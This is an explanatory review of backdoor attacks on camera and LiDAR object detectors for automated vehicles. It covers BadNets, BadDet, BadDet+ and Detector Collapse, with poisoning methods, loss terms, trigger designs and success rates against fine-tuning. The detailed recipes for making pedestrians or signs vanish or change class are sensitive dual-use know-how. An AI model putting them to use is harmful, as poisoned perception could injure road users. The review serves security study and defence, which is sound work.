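# Backdoor attacks on object detection, segmentation, LiDAR and sensor-fusion models

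## How a backdoor enters a perception model

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. The model then fails in the way the attacker intended. Security researchers first showed this on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. An automated vehicle's perception models have a harder task, because they must find every car, cyclist and sign in view and give each a position and a size. They do this from camera images or from the returns of a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

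A vehicle's sensors feed its perception model, whose output feeds the software that chooses a manoeuvre, plans a path and controls steering and speed (Kim and Kaur, 2024, *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*). These later stages do not usually handle sensor data, so if the perception model misses a pedestrian, the planner does not account for that pedestrian when it chooses a path.

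### A patch and a false label

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the classic backdoor in *BadNets*, beginning with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a false label. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the network on it, in some runs adjusting settings such as the step size to make the attack work. They repeated this for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a normally trained network, which was 99.5% accurate. On images with the bright pixels, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

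The user in this scenario prescribes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger. The ordinary weights have to detect it as well as perform the normal task. In the digit network, some first-layer filters appeared to respond only to the trigger.

Nobody has to tamper with the training objective for this to work. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, write the objective of such attacks as a sum of separate terms. Leaving out a term for how visible the trigger is, which plays no part in BadNets, it comes to

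$$\min_\theta \;\; \frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_t\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images, $n$ the number of poisoned ones, $x'$ an image with the trigger, $y_t$ the label the attacker wants, and $\ell$ the usual loss, which penalises wrong answers. When $\lambda = n/(N-n)$, the sum equals the average loss over the whole training set, up to a constant factor, so the victim minimises it by training normally.

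If an attacker alters 500 of 10,000 training images, the poisoning rate (the share of altered samples) is 5%, and $\lambda$ is 500/9,500, or about 0.05. A network that ignores the patch and gets 1% of the clean images wrong makes 95 mistakes on those and another 500 on the poisoned images. A network that has learned to respond to the patch makes few mistakes beyond the 95, so training pushes the weights towards this second network.

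Poisoning rates from different papers are hard to compare. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies instead of altering images in place, so 500 copies added to 10,000 originals make up 4.8% of the final set rather than 5%. In driving data, the rate is usually the share of whole images or LiDAR frames that are poisoned. Each may hold one car or thirty, so we can't infer from a 5% rate what share of the cars carried a trigger. In the digit experiments, the attack already worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the data. Higher shares made the trigger more reliable but also caused more errors on clean images.

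BadNets is a dirty-label attack, one that changes annotations as well as, or instead of, the sensor data. Li and colleagues point out that even when the trigger is invisible, someone who compares the images with their labels can notice that they disagree. A clean-label attack changes only the sensor data and leaves every annotation correct. It is harder to carry out because the network can learn to label a picture of a dog "dog" from the dog's own features, so training does little to link the label to the trigger. Li and colleagues describe an early solution, which was to disturb those features first so that the network relied more on the trigger. *Mirage* (2026) applies the clean-label approach to LiDAR by poisoning a fraction of the training frames and keeping all their labels.

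### Adversarial examples and spoofed sensors

Two other attacks can produce the same failure on the road, and discussions of vehicle security often mix them up with backdoors.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that an honestly trained model gives a wrong output. The journal version of *BadNets* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from a backdoor attack, in which the attacker corrupts the model itself. To fool an honestly trained model with a sticker, an attacker has to search for a pattern to which that model happens to be vulnerable, and the result may look odd. A backdoor attacker has access to training and so can choose the pattern in advance, such as a yellow Post-it note. However, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control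 of both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

LiDAR spoofing needs no access to the model. The attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor while the vehicle drives, adding points that correspond to no object or removing points that belong to a real one. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a device that could aim at a car's LiDAR from 110 metres away while the car drove at 60 km/h (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). Their removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at that speed.

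A spoofer has to bring hardware and track each victim, whereas a backdoor trigger can be an inert object and threatens every vehicle that runs the poisoned model. Some recent LiDARs mark their own pulses to recognise foreign light. This helps against spoofing but not against backdoors, because a trigger object reflects the sensor's own light. Training can still make a detector easier to spoof, even when nobody has planted a trigger. In *ATLAS*, a benchmark of simulated spoofing attacks, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) found that detectors with better scores on clean data were more easily fooled by injected points, and traced this to a common training practice that draws extra objects from a database.

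### What the models output, and how they learn it

A camera-based object detector takes an image and outputs a list of detected objects. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) represents each detection as a triple $(\hat b, \hat l, \hat s)$, where $\hat b$ is a rectangular box given by two of its corners, $\hat l$ is a class such as "car", and $\hat s$ is a confidence score. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object, then classifies and refines them. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes in a single pass.

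Either way, there are many candidates. Zeng and colleagues give 20,000 for the first stage of Faster R-CNN. During training, the software matches the candidates with the boxes drawn by human annotators. It penalises the detector for giving matched candidates the wrong class or misplaced edges, and trains it to treat most of the rest as background. The detector therefore learns where objects such as cars are from the annotated boxes, and learns what counts as background from the areas without them. An attacker who poisons the training data can exploit both.

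Several candidate boxes usually remain for the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident of these overlapping boxes and discards the others. *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026) notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks still depend on NMS. Detectors that follow DETR, a design based on the transformer architecture, don't need it because their training matches each annotated object with exactly one predicted box, as *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) explains. The YOLO family dropped NMS with YOLOv10, according to *RT-DETRv4* (2025). An attack that works by disrupting NMS may therefore fail on a newer detector.

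A segmentation network assigns a class (road, pavement, car, person) to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so an image of 1,000 by 500 pixels has half a million labels. The training loss is typically an average over the pixels. An attacker who can edit the annotation can relabel any region, even just the pixels of a single pedestrian.

LiDAR detectors start from a point cloud, the set of 3D points that the sensor returns. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes each point as three coordinates plus the intensity of the reflected laser. The points are unordered and vary in density, whereas convolutional networks need a regular grid. Some detectors therefore project the cloud onto a plane and treat it as an image. Others divide space into small cubes, called voxels, or vertical columns, called pillars, and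 compute features for each cell. VoxelNet, SECOND and PointPillars, which recur throughout the attack literature, work this way. Still others process the points directly. The detector outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a position, length, width, height, heading and class. Camera boxes lack the heading and true physical size, so LiDAR boxes give an attacker more values to falsify.

Many vehicles combine cameras and LiDAR. In feature-level fusion, one network extracts features from the image and the point cloud, merges them and then makes a prediction. It trains on pairs of images and point clouds that share one set of annotations, so a false annotation corrupts what the network learns from both sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a separate step reconciles the two lists of detected objects. The detectors may have been trained on separate data, in which case the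 attacker has to poison both datasets or rely on the reconciling step to accept the poisoned detector's output over the other's.

### More goals, and a harder count

BadNets showed that the classifier attack can work unchanged on an object detector. Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with a trigger the size of a Post-it note on some of the signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attackers changed only the signs' class labels, not their bounding boxes, so in effect they attacked the classifier inside the detector.

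An attacker who also edits the bounding boxes can cause other failures. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) was the first to describe them, with triggers that make an object appear, vanish or change class. In later work on LiDAR, triggers also produce boxes of the wrong size. The resulting accidents differ, since a vehicle brakes hard on a motorway for a phantom pedestrian but hits a real one that the model fails to detect.

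Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) observe in *BadDet+* that most detectors represent the absence of an object as its own class or as a low score for every class, so making an object disappear amounts to misclassifying it as background.

Attacks on a classifier are simple to score because each stamped image has one answer. Scoring attacks on a detector requires a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover together. Suppose a car fills a box 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and the detector places a box of the same size 40 centimetres too far to the left. Each box has a volume of 12 cubic metres, the overlap is 9.6 and the two together cover 14.4, so the IoU is 0.67. Chan and colleagues count a detection as correct from 0.5, so by their rule the detector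 has found the car. In ATLAS the threshold is 0.7, and a removal attack succeeds if no predicted box reaches it. The same box would therefore count as a successful removal, although the planner still receives a car in nearly the right place. For phantom objects, the higher threshold makes the attacker's task harder, because the false box has to be placed more precisely.

The standard accuracy score for a detector, mean average precision (mAP), is based on IoU. For example, suppose a detector predicts three boxes for a scene with two cars. In order of decreasing confidence, the first box is correct, the second is a false alarm, and the third is correct. After the first box, the detector has found half of the cars with a precision (the share of its boxes that are correct) of 1. After the third, it has found both cars with a precision of 2/3. Average precision is the area under the curve of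 precision against the share of objects found, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. If the average precision for pedestrians is 0.50, the mAP for the two classes is 0.67.

Attackers report mAP on clean data to show that a poisoned model would pass inspection. mAP is a reasonable but coarse measure for this purpose, because an average can hide damage to individual classes. In the stop-sign experiment, which used plain accuracy instead of mAP, the network with the bomb trigger lost only 2.9 points on average, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately would have had reason to question the model.

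The mAP score is a poor measure of an attack's success. If a detector scores 0.80 on each of twenty classes and the trigger erases one class entirely, mAP drops only to 0.76. It can also fall when the attack fails to make an object disappear. Dunnett and colleagues found that one published disappearance attack often produced duplicate and phantom boxes near the object, which lowered mAP even though the model still detected the object.

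The more direct figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered cases in which the intended failure occurs. If 188 of 200 stop signs with a sticker are detected as speed-limit signs, the ASR is 94%. But a detector can return two boxes for one sign, and a vehicle that receives both "stop" and "speed limit" may well stop. Dunnett and colleagues reran BadDet's relabelling attack on FCOS, a one-stage detector, and measured an ASR of 99.45%, but FCOS also reported the correct class for 75.94% of the same objects. Faster R-CNN also reported the correct class for 44.74%.

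An ASR also needs a comparison with a clean model, because a sticker covers part of the sign and an unusual object can confuse any detector. Gu and colleagues made this comparison for a variant of their attack in which the trigger causes a random wrong classification. The sticker reduced the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the sticker was 1.3%, so the backdoor caused most of the errors.

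### Ways in, and three questions for every attack

Li and colleagues distinguish three situations that expose a developer to a backdoor attack: using someone else's dataset, training on an outside platform, and adopting a model that someone else has trained. With each situation in that order, the attacker has more power and the defender has less.

All three occur in driving. Zhang and colleagues, who study LiDAR backdoors, note that developers train on public collections such as KITTI and nuScenes and also gather recordings from car owners, who usually annotate the boxes themselves. These owners therefore control both the sensor data and the labels. In 2019, Gu and colleagues examined two popular repositories of finished models, the Caffe Model Zoo and the Keras library, and found weaknesses in both that would let an attacker swap a model while a user downloads it.

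Retraining a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored US sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker, a drop of 13.3 points. The same sticker lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor by only 2.5 points. The fault that survived retraining was weaker and less specific than the original.

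Published attacks assume very different degrees of access, and a high success rate means little until we know three things about the attacker.

- **Can the attacker change labels?** A car owner who uploads annotated recordings can. Someone who only places objects along a road where a mapping car will pass cannot, if the company does its own annotation.
- **Does the attacker know the model?** NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and grey-box in between. Attackers who cannot see the victim's model often train a surrogate, a stand-in of their own, and design the poison on that. The attack then depends on how closely the two models resemble each other.
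- **Was the trigger tested on a real sensor?** Pasting a patch into an image file leaves out distance, lighting, viewing angle and, for LiDAR, the physics of reflection. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors trained with pasted-in triggers responded poorly to physical ones.

The attack in BadNets is effective, but it assumes an attacker who sets the labels, knows the architecture and runs the training. The only physical evidence is one photograph of a stop sign near the researchers' office with a yellow Post-it note on it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

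## BadDet: making objects appear, vanish or change class

BadDet, by Chan and colleagues, edits bounding boxes as well as class labels, whereas BadNets only relabelled stop signs. The attacker alters a small share of a dataset's images and annotations and publishes the result. The victim then trains a detector on it in the ordinary way, without the attacker's involvement. In the main experiments, the trigger is a small, half-transparent chessboard patch blended into the image, and the attacker's target class is "person".

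### One image, four edits

A street photograph might have two annotated objects, a person on the pavement and a car. The annotation lists each object's class and the corners of its box. The four attacks edit this list as follows.

| Attack | Position of the patch | Annotation after the edit | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A random spot, such as the empty road | Person, car, and a new "person" box around the patch | 10% |
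| Regional misclassification | A corner of the car's box | Person, and the car's box with the class "person" | 30% |
| Global misclassification | A corner of the whole image | Person, and the car's box with the class "person" | 30% |
| Disappearance | A corner of the person's box | Car only | 20% |

The phantom box in the appearance attack can be much larger than the patch. Chan and colleagues drew a box 30 pixels wide and 60 high, roughly the shape of a standing person, around a 9-by-9-pixel patch.

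The two misclassification attacks produce the same annotation and differ only in how many patches they need. The regional attack needs one for each object, while the global attack relabels everything in view with a single patch. With the global attack, one poster beside a road could in principle make the detector label every car in the frame as a pedestrian.

### What a deleted box does in training

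Training treats unlabelled areas as background, so deleting the box around a person removes one example of a person and adds one of background. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (Yang, Liang and Carin, 2020) describes the same effect for boxes that annotators forgot to draw.

The first stage of Faster R-CNN shows how this happens. According to *Faster R-CNN* (2015), training counts a candidate box as an object if its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.7, or if no other candidate fits that box better. It counts a candidate as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3, and ignores the candidates in between. Apart from a constant factor, each remaining candidate $i$ adds this amount to the loss:

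$$-a_i \ln q_i \;-\; (1-a_i)\ln(1-q_i) \;+\; w\,a_i\,d_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the network's predicted probability that the candidate contains an object, and $a_i$ is 1 if the candidate's training label is object and 0 if it is background. The first two terms penalise wrong probabilities. The third, weighted by $w$, penalises misplaced edges, with $d_i$ measuring how far the predicted box is from the annotated one.

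Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a candidate that fits the person closely. While the person's box is in the annotation, $a_i$ is 1 and the loss from that probability is $-\ln 0.9$, about 0.11. If the attacker deletes the box, and the candidate overlaps no other annotated object, $a_i$ becomes 0 and the loss rises to $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.30. The term for misplaced edges disappears because it is multiplied by $a_i$, so training can reduce the loss on this candidate only by lowering the probability that it contains an object.

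YOLOv3 has no separate first stage, but the effect is similar. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) explain in *YOLOv3* that a candidate box that matches no annotated object incurs no loss for its class or position, only for its objectness, a score for whether the box contains any object. Training pushes that score towards zero for such a candidate.

A detector trained on such data still finds people, and research on careless annotation partly explains why. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) randomly deleted 30% of the boxes in a standard dataset, and Faster R-CNN's mAP fell only from 81.3 to 76.8. The detector gave unlabelled objects lower scores but still ranked them well above real background. Wu and colleagues also note that the first stage draws a small random sample from a huge number of background candidates, so the sample seldom includes one that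 sits on an unlabelled object. The second stage receives far fewer regions, many of which contain objects, so most of the damage from a missing box occurs there.

As a simplified example, suppose each person yields one candidate and annotators have missed 30% of people at random. The detector can't tell which people were missed, so it minimises its average loss by giving everyone a probability of 0.7, for a loss of about 0.61 per person. Now suppose the people without a box are exactly the 30% who have the trigger patch. The detector can bring its loss close to zero by giving them a probability near 0 and everyone else a probability near 1. Training therefore pushes the detector to treat people with the patch as background.

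Missing boxes are also hard to spot in an audit. According to a figure cited by Wu and colleagues, 17% of the objects in COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs, have no annotation. An auditor who lists unlabelled people will find mostly honest mistakes, and would have to look for a pattern shared by many of the unlabelled people.

### Results from 2022

Chan and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 models trained on COCO and PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes. Neither is a driving dataset. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

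| Attack | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Regional misclassification | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Global misclassification | 61.5 | 47.4 | 75.7 | 48.5 |
| Disappearance | 67.3 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

One of the two 75.7 figures may be a misprint, since the paper's text puts the global attack below the regional one for every detector and dataset.

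The appearance attack is the easiest because the detector only has to learn what the patch looks like, with no other object competing for the box. In a disappearance attack, the patch has to override the features of the whole person around it. In a misclassification attack, it has to override the features of a car and make the detector confidently predict "person" instead. The global attack is harder still because the patch may be on the other side of the image from the car. COCO also contains many small objects that the detector misses even with a patch on them, and each of these counts as a failure for the misclassification attack.

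For these success rates, a phantom counts if its confidence and its IoU with the attacker's intended box are both above 0.5. A person counts as vanished if the confidence falls from above 0.5 to below it, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would be enough. Most of the effects were much larger. Vanished people had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the patch. Phantom people averaged above 0.95, so a vehicle could not filter them out by raising its confidence threshold.

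As a control, Chan and colleagues ran clean detectors on objects with the same patches. Fewer than 5% of the objects disappeared, so the poisoned training caused nearly all of the effect.

The choice of target class matters mainly for the disappearance attack. Its success rate on Faster R-CNN fell from 67.3% to 37.2% when the target was "sheep" instead of "person", while the other attacks still reached between 69% and 99%. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of sheep they could patch, which meant they poisoned only 1% of the images, compared with 20% for people. By the same reasoning, an attacker who can only edit data would find it harder to hide a rare kind of road user than an ordinary car.

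Moving the patch to random positions made little difference, but it had been in random positions during training too. A detector trained with the patch in only one place may not respond to it elsewhere. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran the global attack on a DETR detector. The ASR reached 87% with the patch at its training position and size, but dropped sharply when they moved or resized it.

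The 2022 figures are now mostly of historical interest. Zeng and colleagues repeated the attacks in 2026 at the same poisoning rates, using Faster R-CNN and the newer YOLOv5. Misclassification succeeded in 88 to 95% of cases and disappearance in 69 to 99.9%. On COCO, disappearance reached 99.9% with YOLOv5, compared with 57.4% for YOLOv3 in the original study. Appearance succeeded in 65 to 99.8% of cases, but it is not the easiest attack on every detector. With YOLOv5 on VOC, it succeeded in 65% of cases, compared with 96.5% for disappearance.

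### What survives fine-tuning

Most developers download a detector already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own, smaller dataset. Chan and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor by training both detectors on poisoned COCO images, then fine-tuning them on clean VOC images.

The appearance attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 92.1% on YOLOv3. The disappearance attack succeeded 63.0% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 50.9% on YOLOv3. Success rates fell to about 18% for regional misclassification and about 14% for global misclassification.

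Clean images contain no patches, so fine-tuning on them never penalizes the detector's response to the patch. The backdoor weakens only if the features it depends on change for some other reason. An appearance attack depends on the features of the patch, which clean data does little to change. A disappearance attack also depends on the features of a person, which should change little because people look much the same in both datasets.

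Misclassification depends on the features of every class that the attacker wants to relabel, and some of these features change a lot. The class "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops in VOC, but only television sets in COCO. After fine-tuning, the patch turned just 5% of "tv" objects into people, but it still did so for 38% of cars. The average of 18% therefore understates the danger for cars, the class that matters most on a road.

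A company that downloads a pretrained detector and fine-tunes it on its own clean recordings therefore can't assume that the result is clean. Researchers commonly fine-tune pretrained models too. Dunnett and colleagues started from COCO-trained weights, where available, for their traffic-sign experiments. It is uncertain whether the same share of a backdoor would survive fine-tuning on road images, because COCO and VOC are both collections of everyday photographs and differ less from each other than from car-camera footage. Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned with a reduced learning rate, so each step changed the weights less. They propose a defence, Detector Cleanse, that checks images while the detector is in use instead of trying to repair the model.

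### Making any object vanish

BadDet's disappearance attack hides objects of one chosen class. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) set out to design a patch that would hide any object it was attached to. They published at about the same time as BadDet and assumed the same kind of attacker, who can edit training data but knows nothing about the model or the training process.

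They put a white patch covering 1% of the bounding box at the centre of randomly chosen objects of any class. They then set the width and height of each of these objects' boxes to zero instead of deleting the annotation. A candidate detection cannot overlap a box with no area, so this should have nearly the same effect as deletion. They used a poisoning rate of 5%, a quarter of the rate that Chan and colleagues used for disappearance.

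On COCO images with a patch on every object, a clean Faster R-CNN scored an mAP of 35.2 and a backdoored one scored 10.6. The backdoor lowered mAP from 35.7 to 7.7 for Sparse R-CNN and from 39.2 to 13.5 for TOOD. On images without patches, no backdoored detector lost more than one point. Fine-tuning the backdoored Faster R-CNN on clean images left its mAP on patched images below 15. Luo and colleagues also stuck a printed patch on objects including a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, filmed them with an iPhone, and showed frames in which the detector missed them, but they gave no success rate.

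They gave no ASR for the digital tests either. This matters because their attack also creates duplicate and phantom boxes, which lower mAP, as mentioned earlier, so a low mAP doesn't show that most objects vanished. When Dunnett and colleagues reran the attack on COCO, Faster R-CNN's mAP on patched images was 3.75, but only 44% of the patched objects had vanished. The figure was 29% for FCOS and 98% for DINO, a DETR-type detector.

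Dunnett and colleagues suspected that the zero-size boxes were the problem, so they tried deleting the boxes instead. This helped a little on FCOS, where 35% of objects vanished, but not on Faster R-CNN, where the share fell to 40%. The rerun may not match the original closely, because Dunnett and colleagues give the original poisoning rate as 25%, while the paper by Luo and colleagues reports 5%. In the rerun, Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean images also fell from 37.0 to 20.4, a drop that a buyer would notice at once and that the original experiment did not show.

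### BadDet+: changing the training as well as the data

The reruns were part of BadDet+, published in January 2026. Dunnett and colleagues had found that earlier attacks looked stronger than they were, partly because of how researchers counted success, so they added a second measure for misclassification. This is the true detection rate, the share of patched objects that the detector still reports under their real class. An attacker wants a high ASR and a low true detection rate. BadDet's regional attack does poorly on the second measure. DINO produced the same double labels described earlier for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, and still reported the true class for 58% of the patched COCO objects.

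Trigger size was another weakness. A patch on a real car looks smaller from farther away, but one earlier attack used a single patch size for both training and testing. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the patch to each object, the attack's success rate (ASR) dropped by 19 to 24 percentage points. Training with patches of random sizes removed this gap.

They attribute the weakness of disappearance attacks to the loss. A detector produces many background candidates for each image, and deleting a box adds only a few more, so the poisoned object has little influence on the weights. Relabelling an object has more influence, but Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several candidates to the same object during training. The training signal to change the label is spread over all of them, and one may keep the true class. This account does not explain why box deletion alone worked so well on DINO.

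BadDet+ adds a term to the loss that acts directly on the predictions around a patched object:

$$P = \sum_{(i,j)} -\log\big[1-\sigma(z_{j,y_i}-\tau)\big], \qquad L = L_{\text{det}} + \lambda P$$

The sum runs only over pairs of a patched object $i$ and a predicted box $j$ that closely overlaps it. Here $z_{j,y_i}$ is the raw score that box $j$ gives to the object's true class, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $L_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's normal loss. If the score for "car" on a patched car is 3 above the threshold, the penalty is about 3.05. If it is 3 below, the penalty is about 0.05 and hardly affects training.

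The penalty only removes the true class. The edited annotation determines whether the attacker's class or background replaces it, so the same penalty works for both misclassification and disappearance.

BadDet+ adds a term to the victim's loss, so the attacker must control the training, as a cloud provider, a contractor or the publisher of a pretrained model would. An attacker who only contributes data cannot do this. Dunnett and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that companies often outsource training. A carmaker that trains its own detectors on recordings from customers is exposed to BadDet but not to BadDet+, while one that buys a finished detector is exposed to both and may never see the poisoned data. The extra computation would not deter an attacker, since it added at most 12 minutes to each pass through COCO.

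With half the training images poisoned, BadDet+ made 97 to 98% of patched COCO objects disappear on all three detectors. Its misclassification attack had an ASR of at least 97% and a true detection rate of about 3% or less. Clean mAP fell by roughly one point on FCOS and Faster R-CNN. On DINO, the disappearance attack lowered it from 50.4 to 44.4, a drop that a buyer with a reference score could detect.

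The traffic-sign tests are closer to driving. Dunnett and colleagues trained the detectors on street images with a blue square pasted onto some of the signs. They tested the detectors on similar images and on a separate set with physical triggers on real signs. The table compares the disappearance ASR, in per cent, of BadDet+ and plain box deletion, averaged over several fixed positions of the square.

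| Detector | Box deletion, pasted trigger | Box deletion, physical trigger | BadDet+, pasted trigger | BadDet+, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0 | 14.5 | 93.8 | 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 62.0 |
| DINO | 94.4 | 70.3 | 97.8 | 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1 | 35.5 | 93.0 | 65.6 |

Both attacks are weaker with physical triggers, but BadDet+ remains well ahead. The measure counts every sign the detector misses, whatever the reason. The 0.5% for Faster R-CNN therefore means that the physical signs were easy to detect and that the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the 62.0%.

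Disappearance attacks can sometimes work through poisoned data alone, although Dunnett and colleagues conclude that they need control of the training to work reliably. Their Faster R-CNN and FCOS results support that conclusion, but in their own tests box deletion hid 94% of signs from DINO. Zeng and colleagues, who also relied on poisoned data, hid up to 99.9% of objects from YOLOv5 and up to 82% from Faster R-CNN. They followed BadDet in hiding a single class and used a patch 29 pixels wide, whereas Dunnett and colleagues hid objects of any class with a patch at most 24 pixels wide and often much smaller. An attacker who only wants to hide one class, such as pedestrians, and can use a conspicuous trigger may not need to control the training.

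For misclassification, the penalty can weaken the attack. On YOLOv5, BadDet relabelled 82% of the physical signs and BadDet+ 68%, and BadDet also left fewer signs with their true class. Dunnett and colleagues explain that YOLOv5's normal loss already penalizes any remaining score for the original class, so the added penalty is redundant and makes training less stable. On Faster R-CNN, by contrast, BadDet gave 94% of the physical signs the false class but also reported the true class for 99% of them. BadDet+ reduced the share still reported with their true class to 27%.

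Dunnett and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, as a buyer with little data of its own might do. In most configurations, BadDet+'s disappearance attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time.

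## Whole-scene attacks and ordinary objects as triggers

In BadDet, the attacker chooses where to place the patch in the image, and most of its attacks affect only objects next to the patch. An attacker at a roadside has less control over what a passing car films. To get around this, some attacks published since 2024 use a single trigger to disable the detector for the whole scene. Others use an everyday object or the way two objects overlap as the trigger.

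### Flooding or blinding the detector

In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who runs the whole training process. The attacker adds a trigger, by default a half-transparent chessboard patch, to 10% of the training images and leaves every annotation correct. The attacker also changes the training loss, so this is not an ordinary clean-label attack. Training minimises the detector's normal loss on clean images and, on images with the trigger, a second loss that is lower when the detector fails. An algorithm adjusts the weights of the two losses throughout training so that neither task dominates.

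One version, called SPONGE, fills the scene with false boxes. Its loss raises the probability that any region contains an object and the confidence of the resulting boxes, so that they pass the filter that removes low-confidence detections. It also shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and NMS doesn't remove them. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels whose centres are 20 pixels apart horizontally have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS would normally discard one. If both shrink to 20 by 20 pixels, they no longer overlap and both survive.

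The flood of boxes also slows the detector, because NMS compares boxes in pairs and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of boxes. *Phantom Sponges* had already described overloading NMS by altering the input to a detector without a backdoor. SPONGE raised the time YOLOv5 took to process a COCO image on a fast graphics card from 5.1 to 114.3 milliseconds. At the slower speed, the detector could not keep up with a camera that delivers 30 images a second, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 1.6 metres while each image was processed, up from 7 centimetres. Detectors without NMS should avoid the slowdown but may still produce the false boxes.

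The other version, BLINDING, instead uses a loss that pushes the object probability towards zero everywhere and evens out the class probabilities. With COCO's 80 classes, an even split gives each class 1.25%, far below any usual confidence threshold.

A clean Faster R-CNN scored an mAP of 37.4 on COCO, or 33.2 with one randomly placed patch in each image. SPONGE reduced mAP on patched images to 0.4 and BLINDING reduced it to 6.6, and neither lowered mAP on clean images by more than 1.6 points. BadDet's global misclassification attack reduced mAP on patched images to 14.4 in the same test.

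As with Luo and colleagues' attack, we can't tell from the low mAP how many objects vanished. A vehicle could detect SPONGE's flood of boxes by counting them or timing the detector, and then slow down or hand over to the driver. BLINDING is probably more dangerous, because its output looks like an empty road.

*AnywhereDoor* (Lu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker choose the failure while the model is in use. The attacker again controls training, and trains a second network alongside the detector to produce a matching trigger for each request. The attacker can request to erase or relabel all objects or one chosen class, or to add false objects. With COCO's classes there are 6,324 possible requests, too many to learn one by one. Lu and colleagues therefore treat "turn cars into buses" as "erase cars" plus "add buses", so the detector only has to learn roughly two patterns per class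 and how they combine.

On VOC, AnywhereDoor made Faster R-CNN miss objects of a chosen class in 86.2% of cases and label objects of one chosen class as another in 80.6%. On COCO, the figures were 54.1% and 58.0%. The trigger is a faint pattern tiled across the whole image, so the attacker has to edit the images between the camera and the detector. Someone with that access to a car could feed the detector a forged scene instead, so AnywhereDoor matters more for detection services that accept uploaded images.

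### From a flat patch to a solid object

Zhang and colleagues tested Detector Collapse with a real camera. They used a YOLOv5 trained on COCO and recorded 100 consecutive frames in each of several zones, between 1 and 5 metres from the trigger and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the attack worked.

| Trigger | Average over angles | Most oblique angles | Average over distances | Farthest zone |
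|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat chessboard patch | 51.6 | 15 to 17 | 34.7 | 0 |
| Flat picture of a basketball | 47.9 | 14 to 15 | 37.6 | 0 |
| Real basketball | 76.3 | 58 to 60 | 75.0 | 40.5 |

For the real basketball trigger, an image-generating model added basketballs of varying appearance to the training pictures, whereas the flat triggers always looked the same. We therefore can't say how much of the gain comes from the ball being round and how much from the variety in training.

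Five metres is a very short range for traffic. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, and a car at that speed covers five metres in 0.3 seconds. A bigger object would fill as many pixels from farther away, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

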